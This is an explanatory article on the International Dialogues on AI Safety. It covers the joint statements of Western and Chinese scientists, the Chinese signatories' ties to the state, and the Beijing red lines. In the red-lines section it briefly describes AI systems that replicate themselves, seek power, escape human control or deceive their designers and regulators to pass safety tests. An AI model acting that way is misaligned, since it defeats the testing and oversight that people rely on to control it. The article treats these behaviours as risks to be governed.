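# Joint AI safety statements by Western scientists and state-affiliated Chinese scientists

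## The dialogues and the question of legitimacy

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which scientists from China and Western countries discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence and sign a joint statement. The extreme risks they discuss include AI systems escaping human control or helping terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and others followed in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

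The participants sign as individuals, but many of the Chinese signatories work for, lead or advise institutions that the Chinese state runs or funds. The joint statements therefore raise the question of whether a Western scientist's signature next to theirs gives the Chinese government legitimacy it has not earned, and whether it gives more or less legitimacy than a Western government's signature would.

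### The meeting at Ditchley Park

Four scientists convened the first dialogue. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell, a professor at UC Berkeley, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI there. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The conveners were evenly split between the two sides, but the Center for Human-Compatible AI's announcement, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), names nineteen signatories, of whom four held posts at institutions in mainland China. The Western side had state ties too, since one British signatory, Sana Khareghani, had formerly headed the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence.

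FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that does AI safety research, organized and facilitated the meeting with Russell's center and the Ditchley Foundation. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI staff, 2023) lists informing intergovernmental processes among the meeting's purposes. The timing fitted that aim. The scientists met earlier in October, and the organizers released the statement on the 31st, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

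According to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk developed the meeting with FAR.AI and then founded the Safe AI Forum, the nonprofit that now runs the dialogues. The forum began as a fiscally sponsored project, with FAR.AI giving it a legal home until it had its own charitable status. FAR.AI announced the end of that arrangement in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, sits on the forum's board in a personal capacity.

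It is unclear who paid for the Ditchley meeting, because FAR.AI and the Berkeley center named partners but no funder in their announcements. The later funding is easier to trace. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists two grants to the Safe AI Forum totaling $1,167,513, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $580,000 for the forum and another $500,000 for the dialogues in 2024, both from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Packard Foundation's grant page, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. These grants total about $2.7 million, all from Western philanthropy, though two Chinese institutes were partners in the Shanghai meeting.

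### The Oxford statement

In the six-paragraph statement, the signatories warn of near-term misuse of AI, since anyone can easily bypass developers' safety filters. In the longer term, they see a serious risk that AI systems will escape human control altogether. They add that even systems that work as intended could destabilize existing institutions. They conclude that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades."

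Most of their recommendations concern domestic regulation. Governments should require registration of every model above some capability threshold, including copies and derivatives of open-source models, so that they can see risks as they emerge. They should also monitor large data centers, track AI incidents and make the developers of the most advanced models submit to independent audits. The signatories also want "red lines" that, if crossed, would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies. Developers would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems will not cross these lines. At the international level, the scientists asked only for a "coordination process" for advanced AI and left its form open.

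They also said that leading developers should spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and that government agencies should fund academic and nonprofit work on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* (2023), *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, whose 24 authors included Yao and Zhang, had just proposed one third for safety and ethics combined.

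A Financial Times report, quoted in the LessWrong post *The actual statement*, was less exact. It gave the third as 30 per cent and called the coordination process an "international regulatory body". It also led with the Chinese academics, so the post pointed out that Bengio and other Western experts had signed too. Concordia AI, a Chinese organization that works on AI safety, expected the Chinese conveners' standing to make the proposals more appealing in China.

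The organizers published the statement in English and Chinese, with different wording. AI safety is a "global public good" in the English version. Economists define a public good as something people can use whether or not they have paid for it, and without leaving less for others. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods, which is the usual argument for public funding. The Chinese version has 全球的共同利益, "the common interest of the world", a vaguer and more diplomatic phrase. Both versions include a call for public and private investment, but only the English wording contains the economic reason for it. By the 2024 Venice meeting, the Chinese text had 全球公共产品, the standard term for a global public good, as the International Dialogues on AI Safety website shows.

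There are other mismatches. AI "may" pose an existential risk in the English version but "will" (将) in the Chinese. AI systems should conform to "appropriate" norms and values in English and to "social" ones in Chinese, and the "existing institutions" that AI might destabilize become "existing social mechanisms". These differences seem more likely to come from loose translation than from concessions to Chinese political sensitivities. The last two could be read as concessions, but an editor who wanted to make the text comfortable for Beijing would hardly have made the sentence about existential risk more alarming. Even so, each signatory's name appears under two texts that do not quite match.

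### Unofficial talks and official texts

Diplomats classify meetings like the one at Ditchley by how close they come to government. *Track II* talks are between people who do not represent their governments, and were originally defined as "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations". *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives the example of the U.S.-Russia Cyber-Nuclear Weapons Dialogue, in which experts from both countries look for ways to reduce the danger that cyberattacks pose to nuclear weapons. In *track 1.5* talks, serving officials join the outside experts in an unofficial capacity. NTI's example is the China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which brought together officials, military officers and think-tank researchers from 2004 to 2019. The United States Institute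 of Peace (USIP) notes that neither kind of meeting carries the official weight of talks between governments.

An *intergovernmental text* is a declaration or agreement that governments adopt. The Bletchley Declaration is the closest example. China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed it at the British summit in November 2023, days after the Oxford statement came out. A Chinese vice-minister of science and technology spoke at the opening session.

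The Ditchley meeting was designed as a track II dialogue, but that category is loose in practice. Peter Jones notes in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that participants range from people with no connection to official life, through non-officials very close to their governments, to officials acting in a private capacity. Several of the Chinese participants in the dialogues are non-officials with close ties to their government. The New York Times reported in *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against ‘Catastrophic Risks’* (2024) that some of these participants' institutions receive state funding and advise the government.

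A track II text commits no government to anything, which may limit how much legitimacy it can give one. But a government can take credit for the text without having promised anything, whereas critics can at least hold a government to a declaration it signed itself.

### Two different costs

Arguments about whether Western scientists should sign with Chinese colleagues often run together two costs that fall on different people.

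The *legitimization cost* is the unearned standing that a government, or its way of governing AI, gains because others sign a text with it or with people tied to it. The Oxford statement, for example, recommended mandatory registration of powerful models. Concordia AI pointed out that China already had similar policies, algorithm registration and security reviews, but that these did not focus on the safety of the most advanced systems. An October 2023 Chinese draft standard for security reviews of generative AI covered, among other things, content that violates "socialist core values". A Chinese official could cite Bengio and Russell in support of registration in general without mentioning what they wanted it for. The gain would be unearned because the two purposes differ. If China used its registry to find models with dangerous capabilities, the same citation would be fair.

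The government can also endorse the scientists. Chinese officials took part in the Beijing dialogue of March 2024, and the Financial Times, in *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* (2024), treated their presence as tacit official endorsement. In that case the state lent its standing to the scientists' proposals, which is what people who want regulation hope for. Legitimization becomes a concern only if the state also gains standing from the meeting.

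Signatories can lose influence or reputation at home because of whom they signed with. American scientists faced this problem during the Cold War, when they discussed nuclear weapons with Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences. President Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance from Pugwash because it feared attacks for dealing with communist stooges. The American scientists therefore lost influence with their own government, whether or not Moscow gained anything.

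Either harm can occur without the other. A senator might attack an American professor over a statement that no Chinese official ever mentions, and a Chinese newspaper might celebrate a statement that nobody in Washington has read. Evidence of harm from legitimization would come from what Chinese officials and party-state media do with the signatures, while evidence of harm to signatories would come from how governments, employers and the press in their own countries treat them afterwards.

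### The 2023 design study

On the day the organizers released the Oxford statement, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide to running such meetings. It concentrates on track II events with American and Chinese participants, most of them technical experts. Fynn Heide, the third author, helped develop the Ditchley meeting, signed the Oxford statement, handled its press inquiries and later became executive director of the Safe AI Forum. The guide is therefore good evidence of how at least one organizer thought about the risks, although Guest, Aird and Heide warn that they had limited experience with safety dialogues. They drew mainly on histories of comparable events, especially Pugwash, and on handbooks of track II diplomacy.

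Guest and colleagues expected much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own institutions, but they also saw several advantages in a public readout, a short published account of what participants agreed on. American and Chinese developers may each hold back from costly safety measures because they believe the other side will not do the same. If experts from both countries publicly declare the same worries in a readout, each side learns that people on the other side are pressing for caution, which weakens that belief. A readout can also point policymakers to specific measures. After scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, the US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from their summary statement.

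Whether to publish participants' names is unsettled. Secrecy lowers the political risk of attending, but it makes a readout easier to ignore and denies participants credit for their work. The organizers at Ditchley published nineteen names. This was probably their most consequential choice for legitimacy, since governments could not have cited a Turing Award winner from an anonymous readout.

Guest and colleagues recommended neutral ground because a venue that seems to give one side symbolic control can put people off attending or speaking freely. They suggested Singapore and Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both Washington and Beijing. The dialogues have been held in neither country. They have alternated between Europe and China, which evens out the hosting over time but leaves each meeting on ground closer to one side. Guest and colleagues wanted non-partisan funding for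 similar reasons. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, whom critics thought biased towards communism.

They then warned of three harms:

- Talk of catastrophe may convince participants mainly that AI will be powerful, and make them want to build it faster. The authors had seen people react this way repeatedly.
- A badly run dialogue may reduce the influence of people who care about safety. Observers may see contact with a geopolitical rival as treacherous, and officials may suspect participants of conducting foreign policy without authority.
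- Researchers may pass on technical knowledge about how to build more capable systems. The authors thought this risk small, because anyone who wants to share such knowledge can already publish it.

The loss of influence is the same as the harm to signatories. The list does not include conferring legitimacy on a government. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer government connections on average than American ones, which might have led them to consider legitimacy. They discussed how these connections might limit what the Chinese participants could say and change how others interpreted it, but not what the Chinese government might gain from the event.

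The omission makes sense given their aim. They counted something as a harm if it would make a dialogue worse at reducing large-scale risks from AI, and extra prestige for Beijing does not obviously do that. It might even help, if it drew Chinese officials towards safety measures. Someone who objects to the Chinese government for other reasons, such as its censorship, will still see the prestige as a harm, and the study's advice may add to it. Guest and colleagues suggest inviting scientists from third countries so that a dialogue looks less like consorting with a rival. This protects the American participants at home, but it also gives the Chinese government a more international list of participants to cite.

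## How the Chinese signatories are tied to the state

Twenty-five people from Chinese institutions signed at least one statement at the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai dialogues. One is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and another runs a start-up. Most are state-affiliated in some sense, but their ties vary widely, from a professor's salary to an appointment to advise the cabinet.

The counts below use the lists under each statement on the International Dialogues on AI Safety website. People count as Chinese signatories if they work at an institution in mainland China, whatever their nationality. Each person appears once per list, under the first job that the organizers give. The exceptions are Fu Ying, the former vice minister, and Xue Lan, a government adviser, who appear under their government ties because the organizers give no job for Fu and leave out Xue's advisory role.

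| Kind of tie | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former senior official | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adviser to the central government | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Staff of a ministry's research institute | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Current or former head of the Beijing Academy of AI or Shanghai AI Laboratory | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Other academic or researcher at a state institution | 4 | 6 | 8 |
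| Founder or executive of a company or independent organization | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **Chinese signatories** | **13** | **11** | **15** |
| **All signatories** | **24** | **31** | **32** |

FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists slightly different signatories. It adds Zhang Ya-Qin and the Berkeley professor Dawn Song to the Venice list, which would make 12 Chinese names out of 33, and one Western organizer to the Beijing list. By either count, about four fifths of the Chinese signatures came from people at state institutions. Fu and Xue, who have the closest ties to central government, signed all three statements, as did Andrew Yao.

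### From former minister to company founder

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was one of the highest-ranking women in the history of China's foreign ministry. She now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. She no longer speaks for the government, but people abroad may think she does. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* called her "a representative of China" when she attended the summit in February 2025. She also argued there with her co-signatory Yoshua Bengio. He has warned that releasing powerful models openly could be catastrophic, whereas Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, defended open models, arguing that outsiders can find their faults more easily.

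The organizers list Xue Lan as a dean and institute director at Tsinghua. His biography at Schwarzman College, which he heads, also lists him as a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet, and chair of the national expert committee on AI governance. In 2021 that committee published ethical norms for AI that included keeping it under human control at all times. Xue also has American ties through Carnegie Mellon, where he earned his doctorate and is an adjunct professor, and the Brookings Institution, where he is a nonresident fellow.

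Wei Kai and Hu Naying work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Wei directs its AI institute, where Hu is a senior executive. Both also chair groups in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the ministry guides. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the voluntary safety commitments that the alliance published in December 2024. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that five more had joined by July 2025 and that CAICT was still promoting the commitments. Wei and Hu are therefore closer to Chinese AI policymaking than most of the professors on the lists.

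The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a laboratory that builds advanced models with money from the central government and the city of Beijing. Guest and colleagues called it a quasi-government organization and doubted that the United States had an equivalent. Its founding chairman, its chairman at the time and its director all signed the Beijing statement at a meeting BAAI co-hosted, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The US government has since put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai meeting. Its director, Zhou Bowen, attended but did not sign the statement, although two of his researchers did.

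Andrew Yao is an eminent professor at Tsinghua, a state university, where he leads two computing schools. He has trained many of the people who run Chinese AI start-ups, and President Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of praise in 2024. Zeng Yi was at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences when he signed in Beijing and Venice. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups* lists him as a member of the science ministry's AI governance committee since 2019, and of expert groups at the UN, UNESCO and the World Health Organization. Under a looser definition of a government adviser, Zeng would therefore count as one, as Xue does. Both men later came under attack in Washington.

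Company founders have the weakest formal tie to the state, though Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) has links to Tsinghua, a state university. Zhang Peng, the company's founder and chief executive, signed in Beijing, and Tang Jie, its chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor, signed in Venice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company grew out of technology that Tsinghua transferred to it. Brian Tse, who signed in Shanghai, runs Concordia AI, which describes itself as an independent social enterprise.

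### The same test on the other side

A signatory counts as tied to a state if they work for, lead or advise a body that a government runs or funds, or used to be an official of one. In Beijing, nine of the thirteen Chinese signatories meet this test, as do eight of the eleven non-Chinese signatories, a slightly larger share. Those eight worked at public universities in Canada, California and Singapore, or at Oxford, which receives public money.

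Political control, rather than public money, is probably what sets the Chinese signatories apart. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials who keep research in line with national objectives. Guest and colleagues also judged in 2023 that the Chinese government probably has more political influence over companies than the US government does. A Tsinghua professor is far less free to attack the Party than a Berkeley professor is to attack the governor of California, which she can do without much fear for her job.

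Several non-Chinese signatories have state ties even under a narrower definition, limited to people who hold or have held a public office or government appointment. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, was assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singaporean government agency. Lam Kwok-Yan, who signed in Beijing and Venice, heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed in Venice, as did a former justice of California's Supreme Court and the chair of a European standards committee who advises the European Union. Bengio leads an international scientific report on AI safety at the British government's invitation.

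Ong, a Singaporean, is the clearest case of a serving official on the three lists. Ong's presence arguably made the Venice meeting track 1.5 rather than track II.

"Nongovernmental" describes both sides of these dialogues only loosely, and the two sides also have ties to each other. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who signed in Shanghai, leads an AI safety program with Zeng Yi, according to the World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025). The conference is a Beijing-based organization that grew out of an annual event run by China's internet regulator. The program's latest report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026), lists contributors from CAICT, state-owned telecoms companies and a French policy group.

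### Spokespeople or policy entrepreneurs

One common view, held by skeptics, is that the Chinese signatories can say in public only what the state permits. If so, Beijing has approved any joint statement in advance, and a Western scientist who signs one is in effect signing with the Chinese government.

A more sympathetic view is that the Chinese signatories are policy entrepreneurs, people who promote their own ideas through whatever openings a political system offers. On this view, they worried about dangerous AI before their leaders did, and they use their recognition abroad to win attention in China.

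The best evidence for choosing between these views is Singer, Elmgren and Guest's history of the China AI Safety and Development Association. Their history draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. The association is a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. It was the main organizational success of the people who had been signing statements.

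Chinese scientists' concern about catastrophic AI risks has been dated to the late 2010s. In 2019, Fu led work on a set of AI principles, one of which was that AI should be safe and controllable. Chinese regulators were then concerned mostly with politically sensitive content. In 2023, prominent Chinese scientists signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, organized by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. They then signed the Oxford statement. At the Bletchley summit that November, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes.

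Some Chinese experts also wanted a national AI safety institute. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several of them responded warmly when Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had signed the Oxford statement, raised the idea. In July the Communist Party's leadership called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" but did not specify which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute. Some set up institutions or websites, and Zeng presented a proposed network at the United Nations in September. The association appeared in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris summit.

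This history suggests that the signatories do not only repeat what they are told. Several raised the issue before the leadership made it a priority, and they disagreed about who should take charge of it. That disagreement is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because Beijing often lets institutions compete before it picks one, or picks none. The statement signed in Venice is better evidence. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on governments to require independent audits before developers release advanced models, while Chinese rules at the time required safety evaluations mainly to keep out politically sensitive content.

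Yao went further at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, where he compared advanced AI to a new species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". It seems unlikely that an official wrote that line for him.

The skeptics' view better explains what the scientists got from the state, which accepted the least demanding part of their program. As of June 2025, the association had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain had given its institute £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The association's website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in its Chinese name. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions. It had no apparent power to test Chinese companies' models.

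The Chinese signatories' concern about catastrophe seems to have been their own, but the state decided how much they could act on it. Policy advocates everywhere face such limits, but in China the limits are tighter and advocates cannot campaign against them.

### The case that co-signing helps safety advocates

If the Chinese signatories are policy entrepreneurs, signing with them may do some good in China whatever the statement says. A Chinese official who hears about loss of control only from a few professors at home can dismiss it as their personal interest. When Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio sign a statement about the same concern, it looks like a serious international topic. China then needs people who can discuss it abroad, and the professors who already know Hinton and Bengio are the obvious choice, which gives them a platform they can also use at home.

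Singer and colleagues support much of this. They conclude that the presence of senior Chinese figures in international forums and publications "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority", although one secondary to economic growth. In their account, the topic and the people who cared about it gained legitimacy. The same signature can also have the drawback of legitimizing Beijing, since the association that gave the scientists a platform also gave Beijing a place in conversations about frontier AI.

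The association's membership fits the argument. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, 2026) lists eight founding institutions. Someone from each of six of them had signed a statement at the dialogues before the association launched, and CAICT's staff signed one five months after the launch. However, few institutions in China work on extreme AI risks, so the same ones might have joined the association even without the dialogues.

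It is also unclear how much credit scientists' statements deserve. When Singer and colleagues write about legitimacy, they give two examples, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the Bletchley summit, which was a meeting of governments. They mention the Oxford statement as a sign of growing concern among Chinese experts but do not estimate its separate effect. Their sources may also favor the entrepreneurs' account, since people who built an organization tend to remember their own role favorably. Guest and Heide had also co-written the 2023 guide to dialogues.

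In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference for policy and regulation. He is well placed to know, but he helped convene the dialogues and did not name any such policy.

The advocates' position has shown some signs of improving since. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, the association organized the event's first plenary session on safety. The following July, Xi Jinping spoke at the same conference about AI "loss of control" (失控). In DigiChina's *Forum* on that speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said this was the first time he was known to have mentioned the risk specifically for AI. She was not convinced that China's leaders share the international safety community's worries, because "control"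 in Chinese policy can also mean political control or cybersecurity.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, explained the change in tone differently. She said Chinese models had come close to the frontier, so claiming global leadership now meant engaging with concerns that other countries share. If she is right, international statements would still matter as evidence of those concerns, but Chinese scientists would not need to have persuaded anyone. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, a view quite different from Yao's.

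There is fairly good evidence that international recognition helped Chinese safety advocates get an organization and an audience. Joint statements in particular may plausibly have helped too, but this is much less certain. There is little evidence yet that either the recognition or the statements have changed what Chinese developers must do.

### What a signature shows about state approval

Yao has signed at every dialogue from Oxford to London, which suggests that the authorities tolerate the activity; a single signature would show only that nobody stopped him. His institute, Tsinghua IIIS, announced the latest signing itself in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). A state university would probably not have publicized the declaration if it expected trouble over it.

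Showing that the state endorses the dialogues takes more evidence than showing that it tolerates them. The association is a useful comparison because the state's approval of it is on record. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* records Fu saying in Paris that China had established the association "with government support". In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a center at China's economic planning agency, said the same at the association's plenary session. Concordia AI called this the first public confirmation by an official. A year later Tsinghua's governance institute was describing the association as "representing China". For the dialogues, the closest evidence of endorsement is FAR.AI's report that officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the statement on red lines. That report came from the organizers, who did not name the officials, and enthusiasm at a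 meeting does not commit anyone to shutting down a model.

Wei and Hu work for an institute under a ministry and probably needed at least their managers' consent to sign. Their signatures are therefore better evidence that officials were comfortable with the statements than Yao's, because his fame gives him more room to speak. Zhang Peng's signature is mainly evidence about Zhipu.

Reading official disapproval into a missing name is just as risky. Zhou Bowen did not sign in Shanghai, but his laboratory co-hosted the meeting and two of his researchers signed. A few days later, Huo publicly praised the laboratory's "45-degree law", Zhou's proposal that AI safety should advance in step with AI capabilities.

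## The Beijing statement of March 2024

The second dialogue took place on March 10 and 11, 2024, at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), the state-funded laboratory. On the first day, the scientists compared research agendas, discussed possible regulation and agreed on a statement. On the second, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. In their release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organizers named one of the executives, Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. They gave neither the names nor the ministries of the officials who "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, so outsiders cannot tell whether those officials regulate AI or promote it.

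Two weeks later, on March 24, Wu Zhaohui spoke about AI at the China Development Forum. Wu was the vice minister of science and technology who had represented China at the Bletchley summit. He acknowledged that AI could threaten humanity's common interests, but Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the speech contained no new official position. The speech is only a rough measure of the scientists' influence, but it gave no public sign that they had impressed anyone in his ministry.

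Twenty-four people signed, thirteen of them from Chinese institutions. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, joined for the first time. So did two people from Chinese companies that build large models: Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Concordia AI considered their signatures notable because neither had previously expressed major concern about the most advanced AI, but added that the statement did not commit their companies to anything.

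### The five red lines

The scientists had called for red lines at Oxford but had not specified any. In Beijing they set five in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and promised to add more at later meetings.

The first item on the list is autonomous replication and improvement. The scientists wanted people to approve and help with any step by which a system copies or improves itself, including making new systems of similar or greater ability. The worry is that nobody could shut down a model that had spread to other computers. Because the text requires human help as well as permission, approving the whole process in advance would not be enough. A team could still use AI to help design a better model, as long as people did a real share of the work.

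The next red line, on power seeking, forbids actions by which a system would "unduly increase its power and influence". The scientists did not define "unduly", although which actions the line forbids depends almost entirely on that word. The line also covers only the power of AI systems themselves, so a government or company that uses AI to increase its own power does not cross it.

The scientists ruled out AI systems that would breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, or that would "substantially" help "actors" to design weapons of mass destruction. To judge whether help is substantial, an evaluator has to compare what someone can do with the model to what they could have done with textbooks and a search engine. The text makes no exception for states, so read literally, it would bar nuclear powers, including China and the United States, from using AI to design much better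 warheads. The officials who welcomed the statement probably did not read it that way.

The red line on cyberattacks covers systems that can autonomously carry out attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. It does not cover systems that make human hackers more effective. It arguably also excludes quiet espionage, which both governments conduct, because stealing secrets often causes no measurable loss.

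The last red line, on deception, covers only systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they would cross the other four lines. It does not cover lying to users or spreading propaganda. Its purpose is to protect testing, because a model that can hide a dangerous ability will pass any test for it.

The scientists restricted a system's abilities in replication, cyberattacks and deception, but only its actions in power seeking. Evaluators can test an ability before release, without waiting for harm, but restricting abilities is a much stricter standard, because a model that could copy itself would cross the red line even if it had never done so. The scientists set no numerical thresholds, but they asked for methods of measuring all five red lines before there was a serious risk of any system crossing them.

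### How governments would enforce them

The scientists addressed most of the enforcement measures to governments. They repeated the Oxford call for registration, this time for models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration would give each government "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". They did not repeat the Oxford demand for an immediate shutdown of any system that crossed a red line.

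The statement's boldest proposal is that a country's access to global markets should depend on whether its AI regulations meet global standards, as determined by an international audit. If auditors found American or Chinese rules inadequate, companies from that country would lose foreign customers. China's government usually resists outside judgment of its domestic laws, so Beijing seems unlikely to have dictated this clause. It is also possible that officials did not mind it because the statement was not binding.

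The signatories wanted multilateral institutions to govern the development of artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or surpasses human abilities. These institutions would have enforcement powers and would share the benefits broadly. They would also have to reconcile two aims that the scientists put in one sentence: preventing the spread of the most dangerous technologies and ensuring wide access to AI's benefits. An American official could cite the first aim to defend export controls on chips, and a Chinese official could cite the second to oppose them.

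Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. Nobody had such a proof for a large language model in 2024, so in practice developers would have relied on tests.

As at Oxford, the scientists called for AI developers and government funders to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Concordia AI reported that one signatory, BAAI's founding chairman Zhang Hongjiang, suggested a lower share at a Chinese roundtable later that month. He said safety and security should get at least 10 or 15 per cent, even though he put the share in nuclear plant equipment at 95 per cent. He may have seen a third as a goal, or he may have signed a text he only partly agreed with. People often do that with joint statements, which is a reason not to treat every clause as each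 signatory's personal view.

### What the statement leaves out

The statement does not mention surveillance, censorship or human rights. It also leaves out most military uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, because its red line on weapons is about weapons of mass destruction. The registration proposal sets no limits on how governments may use their new powers. Governments could use the same "levers" that would stop a dangerous model to remove a chatbot that criticizes them. This is a realistic concern in China, where regulators already review chatbots for political content.

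The Chinese signatories may have vetoed some of these subjects, but the evidence suggests they did not veto military use. Xue Lan, the government adviser, publicly called for a ban on military applications of AI within weeks of the meeting, according to AI Safety in China. A red line on military use would also have been awkward for the US government, since American developers sell AI to the Pentagon.

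The simplest explanation for most of the omissions is that the organizers set up the dialogues to discuss extreme risks from AI, and a narrow agenda makes agreement easier. The omission of censorship is harder to explain, because a Chinese professor could hardly have signed a criticism of it, and the organizers must have known that. Either the narrow agenda or the political limits on the Chinese participants would have kept censorship out, so readers cannot tell from the text which one did.

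The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025, has a wider scope and lists widespread disinformation and systematic human rights violations among AI's dangers. More than 300 prominent people support it. A broad call can therefore attract many supporters, although it may be harder to gather a few signatories from two rival countries than many from around the world.

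### The Cold War comparison

The scientists began by writing that during the Cold War "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", and that humanity needs to coordinate again. The comparison puts China in the Soviet Union's place as the other superpower. It blames neither side and presents each as needing the other to survive.

The Chinese government wants to be treated as an equal in this way. China may have earned that standing, because no agreement on extreme AI risk would work without a country that builds some of the most advanced models. But a country can be necessary to an agreement without governing AI well, and the scientists did not claim that China or the United States governs it well.

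The Cold War comparison may not have pleased everyone in Beijing, since Chinese diplomats routinely condemn "Cold War mentality" in American policy and the signatories were likening the present to a cold war. China also fits the comparison poorly because it denounced the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain limited nuclear testing, and it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. The Chinese version of the passage, on the International Dialogues on AI Safety website, is slightly warmer than the English. It uses 合作, "cooperation", where the English has "coordination", a word that can also describe rivals who work together only to avoid a disaster.

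This account also gives scientists a share of the credit alongside governments, which is open to dispute. In a discussion of the Financial Times report on the statement on the technology forum Slashdot, one user credited deterrence and the great powers' wish to keep their nuclear monopolies. Another argued that arms treaties worked because each side could detect the other's nuclear tests, whereas nobody can detect the use of an AI model in the same way. The comments were anonymous, but the point about detection is a real difficulty for the proposal, because an audit of a country's regulations would not necessarily find a secret training run.

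### The publicity

The organizers dated their release March 17, six days after the meeting. The Financial Times had published its report by March 18, so either could have come first. The newspaper reported that Chinese officials had attended, but named only four signatories (Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao) and mentioned no state ties. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) named the same four in the same order and left out the officials. It quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher and signatory, on the "remarkable agreement" he found at the meeting.

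These reports did not mention that one signatory, Fu Ying, was a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Concordia AI included this in its newsletter, but the organizers' list gives her name without a title. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to hide her career, which is easy to look up. Still, leaving it out was a risk for the Western signatories, because readers who first hear about it from a hostile source may suspect concealment.

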